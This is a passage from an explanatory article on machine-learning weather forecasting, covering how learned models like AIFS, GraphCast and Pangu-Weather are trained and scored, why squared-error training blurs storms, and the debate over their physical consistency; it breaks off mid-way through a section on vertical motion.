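# Machine-learning weather forecasts in operational use: where they add value despite weaker physical consistency

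## How weather forecasts are computed, learned, corrected and scored

Machine-learning weather forecasting uses a learned model, which is a statistical model, usually a neural network, fitted to decades of past weather. A physics-based model solves the equations of atmospheric motion numerically, a method called numerical weather prediction (NWP). Physics-based models have been the main tool of forecasting since the 1950s and still run every day, now alongside learned models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that supplies global forecasts to national weather services, made its first learned model fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025). NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, has also deployed learned global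 models and a hybrid system that pools learned and physics-based forecasts.

Learned models take very little computing power to run and often score better than physics-based ones, but their fields of wind, temperature and moisture can fit together less well than physics requires. A good part of the disagreement about when such a forecast is still worth adding to a physics-based one stems from how forecasts are made and what earns a good score on the usual measures.

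### From observations to a physics-based forecast

A forecast starts with measurements. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Most come from some 90 satellite instruments (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). These instruments record radiation, and meteorologists infer the air's temperature and humidity from the wavelengths at which gases absorb and emit it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure conditions more directly, but surface measurements are sparse over oceans, deserts and the polar regions.

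Observations leave gaps, so the centre takes a short forecast from its previous run, which has a value everywhere, and adjusts it to fit the new observations. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) calls this method four-dimensional variational data assimilation. The fourth dimension is time, because the method fits observations across a window of several hours. Since a physics-based model produced the short forecast, the analysis reflects that model's physics where there were no instruments.

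The physics-based model starts from the analysis and steps forward in time. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, which in the IFS are about 9 km across and stacked on 137 levels. It uses the laws of fluid motion and thermodynamics to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Processes smaller than a box, such as turbulence or the updraught of a single thundercloud, need simplified formulas (parametrisations), which are a persistent source of error. Smaller boxes help, but Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* that doubling the horizontal resolution takes roughly eight times the computing power, because it requires twice as many boxes in each horizontal direction and time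 steps half as long.

The equations in a physics-based model more or less guarantee that its forecast is physically plausible, even when it is wrong. The model may put a storm 200 km from where it strikes, but the storm's winds and pressures will be consistent with each other.

### Ensembles and post-processing

The analysis is never exact, and small errors in it grow. Uncertainty therefore rises with lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, and rises faster on some days than on others. After about two weeks, most of the information in the starting state is gone, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

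Weather services estimate the uncertainty in a forecast by running the model many times. ECMWF and its US counterpart began doing this operationally in 1992, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026). Each run, or member, starts from a slightly different version of the analysis, and random disturbances to the model represent its errors. Together, the members form an ensemble. The IFS ensemble has 51 members, reaches 15 days ahead and runs four times a day. If 17 of the 51 members forecast a gale at a port on Friday, the ensemble gives the gale a probability of one in three.

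For years ECMWF also issued a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, which many studies compare learned models against. In May 2026 ECMWF (2026) announced that it had removed the duplication between HRES and the ensemble's control, the member that starts from the undisturbed analysis.

The model's output is called the raw forecast, and most users never receive it in that form. A grid box 9 km across can contain both a ridge and a valley, so the temperature forecast for the box may not match the temperature at a station in the valley. Models also repeat the same errors. If a model's two-day temperature forecasts for a valley station have been 2 °C too high on average, anyone with a record of past forecasts and observations can calculate that error and subtract it from new forecasts. This is the simplest form of post-processing.

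Post-processing is decades older than learned weather models. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Perfect Prog, a 1959 regression method that used relations found in observations alone. Model Output Statistics (MOS) followed in 1972. It relates observations to the forecast model's predictions, so the regression picks up the model's systematic errors. NOAA's *What is MOS?* describes the current American version, a multiple linear regression on model forecasts, earlier observations and geographical and climatic data. Some methods for ensembles also correct the spread of the members, such as ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a simple regression that turns an ensemble into a corrected probability distribution.

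Vannitsem and colleagues, most of whom work at European weather services, think statistical correction should be part of any operational forecasting system, because it helps however sophisticated the model is. But it has limits, and NOAA lists several for MOS. MOS does not correct errors specific to a particular weather situation, does not predict events that depend on mesoscale features (roughly a few to a few hundred kilometres across), and needs a new sample of past forecasts when the model changes.

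The National Blend of Models combines and calibrates the output of many forecasting systems for the whole United States. Its inputs have included two learned systems since version 5.0 went live on 5 May 2026, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). One product of the new version, for people who have to judge wildfire danger, is the probability that relative humidity will be at most 25% while the wind blows at 15 miles per hour or more.

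### How a learned model makes a forecast

A learned model usually replaces one step in this chain, the physics-based model that turns the analysis into the raw forecast. The steps before and after it can stay the same.

Developers need a long, consistent record of atmospheric states to train such a model. Old operational analyses are poorly suited to this because the system that produced them kept changing. A reanalysis avoids the problem by applying one fixed version of a forecast model and assimilation method to decades of stored observations. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which begins in 1940 and has a resolution of 31 km. Developers commonly use only the years from 1979, when the modern satellite record starts. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will have a resolution of 14 km, and ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected date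 for the first data.

AIFS Single, the single-forecast version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a typical learned system. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Each state consists of temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities on 13 levels, plus surface conditions, at about 540,000 points around the globe. During training, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the reanalysis, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss. Moldovan and colleagues repeated this 260,000 times on data from 1979 to 2022. Neither the network nor its training uses equations of motion, so any consistency between the predicted winds and pressures is learned from the examples.

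Each step of the model covers six hours. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 steps and a fifteen-day forecast 60. The errors of each step carry over into the next. The second phase of training is meant to limit this accumulation. Moldovan and colleagues ran the model over longer and longer chains, up to 12 steps or 72 hours, and adjusted it to reduce the error along the chain. For this phase they used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, which resemble what the model starts from in daily use. Another way to limit the accumulation is to use longer steps. AIFS-SUBS, an experimental ECMWF model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, advances 24 hours at a time and so needs a quarter as many steps. However, users get no information about the hours in between, and Shipway and colleagues point out that even the six-hourly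 output of most learned models is coarse for some purposes.

Every day, AIFS starts from an analysis that the physics-based IFS helped to make. Physics therefore enters a learned forecast through both the training data and the starting state, which is why Shipway and colleagues regard most learned models as an indirect blend of physics and data science. This dependence caused problems when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS on analyses from its upgraded 2026 system, and errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes the retraining that removed nearly all of this degradation. The one real exception to the dependence on physics-based analyses is ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP, which trains only on observations and starts from the latest 30 hours of them.

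### Why squared error favours a blurred storm

The loss function determines what kind of forecast a model learns to produce. AIFS Single and GraphCast, a widely used learned model from Google DeepMind, both use mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome across all points.

Suppose that a storm is on its way which will lower the air pressure by 20 hectopascals (hPa) at one of two places, A or B, and leave the other alone. Both places are equally likely. Here is how three forecasts do:

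| Forecast fall in pressure | MSE if the storm hits A | MSE if the storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hPa at both places | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 hPa at A, none at B | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| No fall at either place | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The forecast of two half-strength dips scores best, although that outcome cannot happen. Only the second of the three forecasts shows a storm that could exist, and on average it scores no better than forecasting no storm. When the storm goes to B, the second forecast's error is twice that of forecasting no storm, because the score counts both the storm it missed at B and the one it wrongly put at A. Meteorologists first knew this double-penalty effect as a nuisance in judging physics-based models, because a finer grid gives a model more small features to misplace slightly.

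The example follows from a general property of squared error. Let *μ* be the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that are still possible given what is known at the start, and let *f* be the forecast. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus (*f* − *μ*)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *f* equals *μ*. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the conditional mean. This average of many possible weather maps is usually not itself a possible weather map. A run of a physics-based model, by contrast, produces a single realisation, which is one course that the weather could take.

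The more certain the storm's position is, the closer the conditional mean is to a forecast of the full storm. If the storm has a 95% chance of hitting A, the conditional mean is a fall of 19 hPa at A and 1 hPa at B, with an expected MSE of 19. A forecast of the full storm at A has an expected MSE of 20, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two forecasts. The blurring increases with lead time as the storm's position becomes less certain.

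Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, put this in a form that applies to any signal that is only partly predictable. Let the outcome vary around zero with variance 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the outcome. Then

$$\text{expected MSE} = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is smallest at *σ* = *ρ*. A model whose forecasts correlate with the outcome at 0.5 does best to halve the size of everything it predicts. It then scores 0.75. At full size it would score 1, the same as a forecast of zero every time.

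Networks behave this way in practice. Subich and colleagues tracked a coarse version of GraphCast through its training, measuring temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, about 1.5 km above the ground. The ratio of the predicted patterns' strength to that of the real ones stayed close to the correlation between the two. This ratio dropped early in training, then partly recovered as the predictions improved. When training switched to longer chains of steps, the predicted patterns at longer lead times weakened again.

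Small features suffer most. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a mathematical paper of 2026 on AI weather prediction, gives the squared error of a wave that has the right amplitude *A* but the wrong position as

$$A^2\,[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)],$$

where *ℓ* is the number of wave crests around the globe and Δ*θ* the displacement as an angle. Take a displacement of 50 km. For a planetary wave with five crests, 8,000 km apart, the error is less than a thousandth of *A*². For a convective system with *ℓ* = 200, where the crests are 200 km apart, the forecast is off by a quarter of a wavelength and the error is the whole of *A*², about 1,300 times as large. (The paper's figure is 1,600, from an approximation that only holds for small shifts.) Leaving the wave out altogether costs *A*²/2. So a forecast without the feature scores better as soon as the displacement exceeds a sixth of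 the wavelength, which for the convective system is about 33 km. Few forecasts several days ahead are that precise.

The effect is visible in GraphCast's forecast of storm Eunice, which struck north-western Europe in February 2022. Subich and colleagues show that the forecast, made three and a half days ahead, included the storm but made its winds too light and blurred its structure.

Forecasts made without neural networks can be smooth too. A MOS equation that minimises squared error also retreats towards the average as the lead time grows, and the mean of a physics-based ensemble is as smooth as any learned forecast. Users know that an ensemble mean is not a single realisation, but a map from AIFS Single looks like one. If a smooth learned forecast beats HRES on squared error, part of its lead may come from the smoothing rather than from better prediction of where the weather is going,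 and a simple comparison can fail to separate the two. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers repeated their comparison with an allowance for optimal blurring and found that smoothing alone did not explain the model's advantage.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

A learned model can also produce an ensemble, and ECMWF has run one, AIFS ENS, operationally since 1 July 2025. It adds random noise inside the network so that each run differs, and its training rewards a good set of forecasts instead of one forecast close to the average. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*, the second version, in service since 12 May 2026, produces 51 members out to 15 days four times a day, like the IFS ensemble. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, compares wind maps for one day and ten days ahead. The model trained on squared error has lost fine detail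 by day ten, but individual members of the ensemble trained with the new method show no visible blurring.

The score in that title, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measures the distance between a forecast distribution and what happened, and lower is better. For an ensemble with members *x*₁ to *x*<sub>M</sub> and an outcome *y*, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

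The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, so that the score does not penalize spread that the uncertainty justifies. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

In the storm example, a forecast of 10 hPa at both places is wrong by 10 everywhere, so its CRPS is 10. A forecast of the full storm at A is wrong by 0 or by 20, with equal chances, so its CRPS also averages 10 and the blurred forecast no longer has an advantage. If half the members of an ensemble put the full storm at A and half put it at B, the members at either place lie 10 from the outcome on average and 10 from one another. The ensemble's CRPS is therefore 10 − 10/2 = 5, half that of either single forecast. Averaging the members still gives the forecast with the lowest squared error.

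In this form, the CRPS scores one place and one variable at a time, so it doesn't measure physical consistency, the agreement of a forecast's variables, places and heights with the relations that physics imposes on them. For example, an ensemble in which half the members have a storm at both places and the other half have none also scores 5, although none of its members could occur.

A forecast needs both calibration and sharpness to get a good CRPS. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, and it doesn't depend on what happened. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone distinguish wet days from dry ones. Kocsis and Baran adopt the rule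 that a forecast should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

A common way to check an ensemble's calibration is to compare its spread with its error. On average, the standard deviation of the members should match the root-mean-square error of their mean. Another check is to rank each observation among the members. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, and each should occur equally often over many forecasts. If too many observations fall in the lowest and highest ranks, the members are too similar.

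Ensembles that combine several models trained on squared error tend to give overconfident probabilities, because smoothing removes some of the differences between the members. The first operational version of AIFS ENS had the opposite problem for a range of upper-air variables, where its spread was larger than its error. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, suspect that the starting states are the cause. AIFS ENS used the same initial perturbations as ECMWF's IFS ensemble, but it may need smaller ones because its errors are smaller.

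## Three views on what a learned forecast is good for

Few meteorologists dispute that a forecast can score well and still be physically inconsistent, but they disagree about how useful such a forecast is. Some treat it as post-processing that adds value alongside physics-based output. Others consider physically consistent fields essential because forecasters reason from them and other models use them as input. Developers of learned ensembles, and some researchers who evaluate them, see these newer systems as complete forecasts and think critics have often applied the wrong test.

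### Learned forecasts as post-processing

The post-processing view goes back to *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), in which Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF examined Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an early learned model that rivalled the IFS on standard scores. He found that its winds and pressures became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on, and concluded that it was not a general-purpose simulator of the atmosphere. The journal version, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), extends the criticism to GraphCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet. But Bonavita also thought that such models could already add value for some users.

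Bonavita compares Pangu-Weather to modern multivariate post-processing, which corrects several variables together. A post-processing regression such as EMOS minimises a chosen error over past cases without simulating the atmosphere, and its coefficients are not expected to obey the laws of motion. Pangu-Weather also minimises an average error over past cases, but for the whole globe and dozens of quantities at once. Bonavita says the obvious advantage of a learned model is that it starts directly from the analysis, whereas post-processing has to wait for the output of a physics-based run. The learned model also runs about 10,000 times faster than a physics-based one.

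The comparison also suggests how a learned model can beat a physics-based one without using physical equations. A physics-based model repeats some of its errors whenever a certain kind of weather recurs. A network trained on what followed in many such cases is less likely to repeat them. Bonavita thinks it reasonable to expect learned models to be good at correcting such errors, but he leaves open how much of their good scores comes from these corrections and how much from smooth forecasts.

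He gives three conditions under which a learned forecast can be effective in the medium and extended range, from about three days to some weeks ahead:

- Predictability comes mainly from synoptic or larger scales, meaning weather systems about 1,000 km across or more, such as the highs and lows on a television weather map.
- Physics-based models have significant systematic errors.
- Physically consistent states of the atmosphere are not crucial for the user.

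A gas supplier estimating next week's heating demand in Germany could meet all three. Demand depends on the temperature averaged over a large area, a steady bias in that temperature would be costly, and the supplier doesn't care whether the winds over Bavaria match the pressure field. By contrast, a forecaster predicting where thunderstorms will form this afternoon needs small-scale detail and a coherent picture of wind, heat and moisture.

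Shipway and colleagues at Britain's Met Office call systems "augmented" if they bring in machine learning at the post-processing step, for example by adding learned forecasts to a physics-based ensemble as extra members. They also describe nudging, in which a learned forecast runs first and its large-scale temperatures and winds gently steer a physics-based run. Users of a nudged forecast still receive fields from the physics-based model, so a learned forecast can help even users who don't meet Bonavita's third condition.

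### How far the analogy holds

Post-processed forecasts are often physically inconsistent too, so in this respect the analogy is more favourable to learned models than it may seem. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025), which describes adapting a learned model to the records of the electricity company Hydro-Québec, notes that conventional post-processing usually treats each variable and each site separately. Suppose the raw forecast for a station is 12 °C with a dew point (the temperature at which the air would become saturated) of 10 °C. If one regression lowers the temperature by two degrees and another raises the dew point by one, the corrected forecast has an air temperature of 10 °C and a dew point of 11 °C. In reality, the dew point practically never exceeds the air temperature. Weather services have still issued separately corrected forecasts for half a century, and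 people find them useful.

A learned model differs from conventional post-processing in other respects. Post-processing leaves the physics-based model unchanged and, as *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* points out, cannot forecast anything outside that model's output. If every member of the IFS ensemble sends a storm to Denmark, EMOS has little basis for forecasting it in the Netherlands. A learned model computes its own storm track and may be right when the physics-based run is wrong, which makes it more valuable as a second opinion. It also has no underlying physics-based forecast. A regression adjusts a consistent forecast once, but Pangu-Weather feeds its own output back in at every step, so its departures from physics can build up.

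Bonavita tested a more specific version of the analogy, that a model trained to minimise average error should produce forecasts that look like the mean of an ensemble. He compared the two using power spectra, which show how much a map varies at each wavelength. In the first 24 hours, the members of the IFS ensemble have hardly diverged, and their mean is almost as detailed as the analysis. By day five they place the highs and lows differently, so averaging weakens those too. Pangu-Weather, by contrast, had lost much of the variation at wavelengths below roughly 700 km within a day, yet on day five its large weather systems were still stronger than those in the ensemble mean. Between days three and ten, its average errors were slightly smaller than those of a single IFS run but clearly larger than those of the ensemble mean.

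Huawei's training method probably explains part of this. The loss function was absolute error, which favours the median of the possible outcomes over the mean, but the two are close for many weather variables. The length of the steps probably matters more. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, so a five-day forecast is five one-day steps, and the training never penalised an error on day five. Each step takes a single state as input, with no measure of its uncertainty, and predicts the middle of what could follow within a day, so the forecast doesn't account for uncertainty about where a storm will be on day five. The early loss of fine detail looks more like a limit of the network, which shrinks small features that a better model could have predicted.

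So the analogy fits the training objective better than the output. A Pangu-Weather map is neither a fully realistic state of the atmosphere nor the best average of the possible states. Bonavita expected this to make ensembles of such models harder to build than people assumed, because the usual method treats each member as an equally likely, physically consistent course of the weather. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) later repeated the spectral comparison with an ensemble of learned models. Its members kept a steady level of detail throughout the forecast, while the ensemble mean smoothed out much as the IFS ensemble mean does. The members were still somewhat less detailed than ERA5, and the developers wrote that they had not entirely solved the blurring.

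### Consistency as a requirement

Forecasters usually interpret a model's output rather than just read values off a map. Where winds near the ground flow together, air has to rise, and rising air cools and can form cloud and rain. A forecaster can use this to check a model's rain against its winds, or to infer vertical motion when the model doesn't output it. Pangu-Weather doesn't, and Bonavita warned that the vertical motion a forecaster would infer from its winds is unrealistic. ECMWF's 2023 article *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* had already raised the general concern that scores do not fully capture a forecast's quality.

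*Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026), an interview study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives the fullest account of what practitioners think learned forecasts are good for. It draws on interviews with 18 people in American weather forecasting. Martin compiled a list of 42 candidates who were exposed to AI at work from two community meetings, and held interviews of 30 to 60 minutes in the summers of 2025 and 2026. Six of the 18 worked for private weather companies, three for AI weather start-ups, two at universities, one at a technology company and one at a weather policy firm. The other five worked or had worked for government agencies. Fifteen dealt with learned models in their daily work. Martin and Lin coded the interviews by what people were discussing (observations, data or models), by field of application, and by the hopes and concerns they expressed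 about AI.

The head of a private weather company recalled a workshop at which operational forecasters met a GraphCast researcher from Google DeepMind. One reaction was, "I can't use this. There's no physical consistency." The researcher asked which metrics interested them and offered to optimise for those. Martin and Lin see a mismatch between two ideas of what makes a model trustworthy. Machine-learning researchers usually respond to a bad benchmark with a better one, but forecasters judge a model by their qualitative sense of whether it represents weather properly, which a new benchmark doesn't give them.

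Air-quality, river and ocean models take weather forecasts as input, and often assume that the fields they receive agree with each other. The same company head described learned output "where it's 80 degrees and two feet of snow" (27 °C). A river model given that combination would melt the snow almost at once and forecast a flood. The interviewee wondered whether all those models would have to become AI too. According to Martin and Lin, physical law has served as common ground between disciplines. A hydrologist can use a meteorologist's forecast without knowing how the model works, because both disciplines assume that water and energy are conserved.

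Some interviewees had similar doubts about learned ensembles. A learned model is fast enough to produce thousands of members, but the head meteorologist of an AI start-up asked which distribution those members would come from. Meteorologists have learned to recognise the errors that physics-based models make. But a machine-learning researcher at NOAA had seen learned models produce stationary waves in humidity and pressure that had no clear physical cause and seemed to come from the network's structure.

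Some experiments support that worry. In the atmosphere, tiny errors grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Selz and Craig (2024), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that learned models miss this rapid growth. But when the starting errors were as large as today's, the learned models largely agreed with a physics-based one, so the failure may matter little to current users.

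Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. Its ensembles beat random draws from past years at every gauge, but were worse than those draws at capturing how the gauges vary together. In a simplified mathematical stand-in for the atmosphere, a learned ensemble had a similar weakness even with about twice as many years of training data as ERA5 offers. The weakness was much smaller in an ensemble produced by solving the system's equations. Neither test involved an actual weather model.

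National weather services see consistency as a fundamental prerequisite for putting learned models into operation, according to Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*. Several of these researchers work at the Dutch weather service KNMI. They describe consistency as a proxy for realism that may matter more than statistical accuracy, especially in extreme weather. That makes sense for a storm with few precedents, because an average score over a year of mostly ordinary days is little guide to how a model will handle it. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether the parts of the forecast are consistent with one another.

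Pasquini and colleagues studied forecasts of storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. The forecasts came from Bris, a Norwegian learned model with a "stretched" grid that is fine over northern Europe and coarse elsewhere. Its average wind errors were smaller than those of its physics-based counterpart, but at fine scales its winds did not match its pressure gradients. The researchers stress that a realistic forecast should not be perfectly balanced either, because departures from balance drive changes in the weather. Bris reproduced those departures much less accurately than the balanced flow, and they conclude that its output is no use for studying how physical processes unfold over time. However, the study covered only one storm and used a version of Bris trained on squared error.

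The interviews don't show how common the objection is, because Martin and Lin chose people for their exposure to AI and did not count opinions. The workshop story is one person's recollection. Other interviewees were keener. The head meteorologist of a technology company said that getting a forecast right away would allow better and faster decisions, which is close to Bonavita's point about not having to wait. Martin and Lin also report that learned models have so far been used mostly in consumer products, technology platforms and finance. Public forecasters use them too, though, as in NOAA's National Blend of Models.

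### Learned ensembles as complete systems

Bonavita and the forecasters at the workshop were judging models that issue one smooth forecast. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the criticism of these models comes from comparing them with forecasts that don't estimate the same quantity. A single forecast temperature for Friday can be the mean of the possible outcomes, their median, or the value that only one outcome in ten exceeds. A learned model trained on squared error estimates the mean. HRES estimates none of these because it is a single realisation, which may hit an extreme, overshoot it or miss it. Wessel and colleagues say that two forecasts are comparable only if they aim at the same quantity, and that the score has to suit that quantity.

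Suppose a town's record is 39 °C, and Friday will bring either 34 °C or 40 °C with equal probability. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 37 °C, which never predicts a record. A single realisation predicts 40 °C half the time. Over many such days, an evaluation limited to the days when the record fell would show that the realisation caught half of them and the mean caught none, but it would omit the realisation's false alarms, which fell on the other days. The same thing happens without machine learning. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-breaking occasions HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, was usually warmer than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, although both come from the same physics-based model, the IFS.

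They accept that nobody should read a conditional mean as a possible state of the atmosphere. In their view, this follows from what the developers trained the model to estimate and isn't evidence that it forecasts badly. A muted forecast can still be informative. If a model always predicts half the real departure from normal, a user can correct the forecast by doubling the predicted departure. Wessel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which deterministic learned forecasts, after the best possible statistical correction, carried more information about extremes than physics-based forecasts did. Those corrections were fitted to the test data, so they show what information the forecasts contain, not how much of it a forecaster could extract in advance.

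On this view, a fair test compares ensembles with ensembles. When Wessel and colleagues did this for heat extremes, two learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that physics-based models did better, but they mostly used single forecasts. The learned ensembles also beat the IFS ensemble after it had been corrected with EMOS. This is some evidence against the idea that a learned model is just fast post-processing, though EMOS is one of the simpler post-processing methods and weather services use more elaborate ones.

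Developers make a similar argument about individual ensemble members. According to *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a single member of that learned ensemble is much sharper than a traditional learned forecast and should be compared with a single physics-based run, since both keep a physically plausible amount of detail at each scale. The paper acknowledges that this sharpness makes a member somewhat less accurate at long lead times, when blurry forecasts score better, but reports that one member still outperforms a single member of the IFS ensemble.

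Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make the most ambitious claim. They say in *WeatherNext 3* that their operational learned system takes AI forecasting beyond imitating the separate stages of data assimilation, forecasting and post-processing. The system starts a new 64-member forecast every hour, running out to 15 days, with surface fields in hourly steps on a grid of about 11 km. It also trains directly on reports from weather stations, ships and buoys, and can use a place's elevation to predict its temperature and dew point, a step that a physics-based service would normally leave to post-processing. Analyses represent rainfall poorly, so the model learns to predict two satellite-based estimates as well as the analysis's own.

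WeatherNext 3 also takes a first step toward assimilating observations. In an example from Rasp and colleagues, the time is 14:00 UTC and the latest available ECMWF analysis is from 06:00. The system takes a two-hour HRES forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and adds satellite images up to 13:00, so its newest input is five hours more recent than the HRES fields. It still needs those fields, so it doesn't meet Shipway and colleagues' strict definition of an independent learned system, which uses no physics-based technique once it is in service.

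Rasp and colleagues want the model to learn the distribution of whole weather trajectories, but they train it on the CRPS for each variable, height, place and time separately, which doesn't directly reward physical consistency. Any consistency within an ensemble member has to come from the network's structure, in which a short vector of random numbers perturbs many locations and variables at once.

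### Questions that evidence can settle

Some of this disagreement is about users. The gas supplier can be right to want a learned forecast and the river modeller right to refuse it. Some of it is about different generations of models, since Bonavita's evidence predates the learned ensembles now in service. The rest depends on facts:

- **How large are the physical errors, and at what scales?** Errors confined to features that no user relies on would matter much less than a wrong relation between wind and pressure in a storm.
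- **Do they come from the training target or from learning as such?** If squared error is to blame, models with a different loss should be largely free of them. If Howard and Barnes are right, more data alone won't remove them.
- **How much of the learned models' lead is the removal of systematic error?** If it is most of it, good post-processing should bring physics-based forecasts level at weather stations.
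- **Do the members of learned ensembles get combinations right?** Someone judging wildfire danger needs the chance of strong wind and dry air together, and good separate forecasts of each do not guarantee it.
- **Do learned models hold up in weather more extreme than anything in their training data?** Success with record heat may not carry over to wind or rain.
- **What does a learned forecast save if the physics-based system has to run anyway?** The answer depends on how long learned models will need its analyses, and on how much trust forecasters lose when they cannot check one field against another.

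## How learned forecasts depart from atmospheric physics

A weather map can look plausible and still break a physical relation, so meteorologists check physical consistency by calculation. They use the forecast fields to compute a physically related quantity, then compare it with the same quantity in an analysis or a physics-based forecast. Most of the evidence on learned models comes from four such checks: how much energy the winds have at each scale, whether the winds fit the pressure field, how much of the wind spreads out instead of rotating, and how fast the air must be rising. Bonavita ran all four on Pangu-Weather in 2023. That model is old now, but later researchers have kept many of his tests.

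### Lost detail

The power spectrum of the wind, also called the energy spectrum, gives the kinetic energy at each wavelength. Energy falls steeply towards short wavelengths, so a forecast can lose nearly all its fine detail while its total energy hardly changes. A forecast's effective resolution is the wavelength below which it has clearly less energy than the real atmosphere. This is often much coarser than the model's grid.

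Pangu-Weather has a grid point about every 28 km, so in principle it can represent waves as short as 56 km. But Bonavita found that its forecasts lost detail at wavelengths below 500 to 700 km. IFS forecasts stayed close to ERA5 down to about 200 km and had more energy than ERA5 below that, probably because the IFS grid is finer.

The loss is hard to see on an ordinary map of highs and lows three days ahead, but it is obvious in a typhoon, which has a small core. Typhoon Doksuri did extensive damage in the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS forecast 957 hPa. The observed value was 944 hPa. Both forecast storms were too weak, but the IFS storm was still an active typhoon, while the Pangu-Weather storm was a shallow low.

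### Winds that fit the pressure field

Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation turns air that moves from high towards low pressure, until the air flows along the isobars with the pressure force and the Coriolis force in balance. Meteorologists usually describe pressure aloft by the height of a pressure surface, such as the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa. The wind that exactly balances a slope in that surface is the geostrophic wind:

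$$V_g = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta Z}{\Delta n}, \qquad f = 2\,\Omega \sin\varphi$$

Here *g* is gravity, Δ*Z* the height difference across a horizontal distance Δ*n*, Ω the Earth's rotation rate and *φ* the latitude. At 45 degrees, *f* is about 0.0001 per second, so a height difference of 60 m over 500 km implies a wind of about 11 m/s. If a forecast has that slope but a wind of 5 m/s, either the height and wind fields are inconsistent or another effect, such as friction or a sharp bend in the flow, explains the difference.

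The ageostrophic wind is the part of the wind that the geostrophic formula doesn't account for. It is usually small, but it includes the air flowing into and out of weather systems, so a realistic forecast should have about as much of it as the analysis. Bonavita found that both parts of the wind stayed close to ERA5 at every lead time in the IFS. In Pangu-Weather, both weakened as the forecast went on, and the ageostrophic part weakened faster.

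Blurring can explain this pattern. Geostrophic balance is linear, so an average of balanced maps is also balanced, and a blurred forecast can keep its winds and pressures roughly consistent. The ageostrophic wind is harder to predict, as Bonavita notes, so training on average error shrinks it more than the geostrophic wind.

### Rising air and rain

A related test compares the wind's divergence, which measures how fast air flows away from a point, with its vorticity, which measures how strongly air rotates around that point. The geostrophic wind has almost no divergence, so a model that loses ageostrophic wind should lose divergence too. Bonavita calculated the ratio of divergence to vorticity using their global average magnitudes. This ratio fell steadily with lead time in Pangu-Weather but stayed roughly constant in the IFS and in the ERA5 hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates from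 the physics-based model behind ERA5.

The continuity equation, which states that air is neither created nor destroyed, turns the link between converging winds and rising air into a number:

$$\omega(p) = \omega(p_s) - \int_{p_s}^{p} (\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u})\,dp$$

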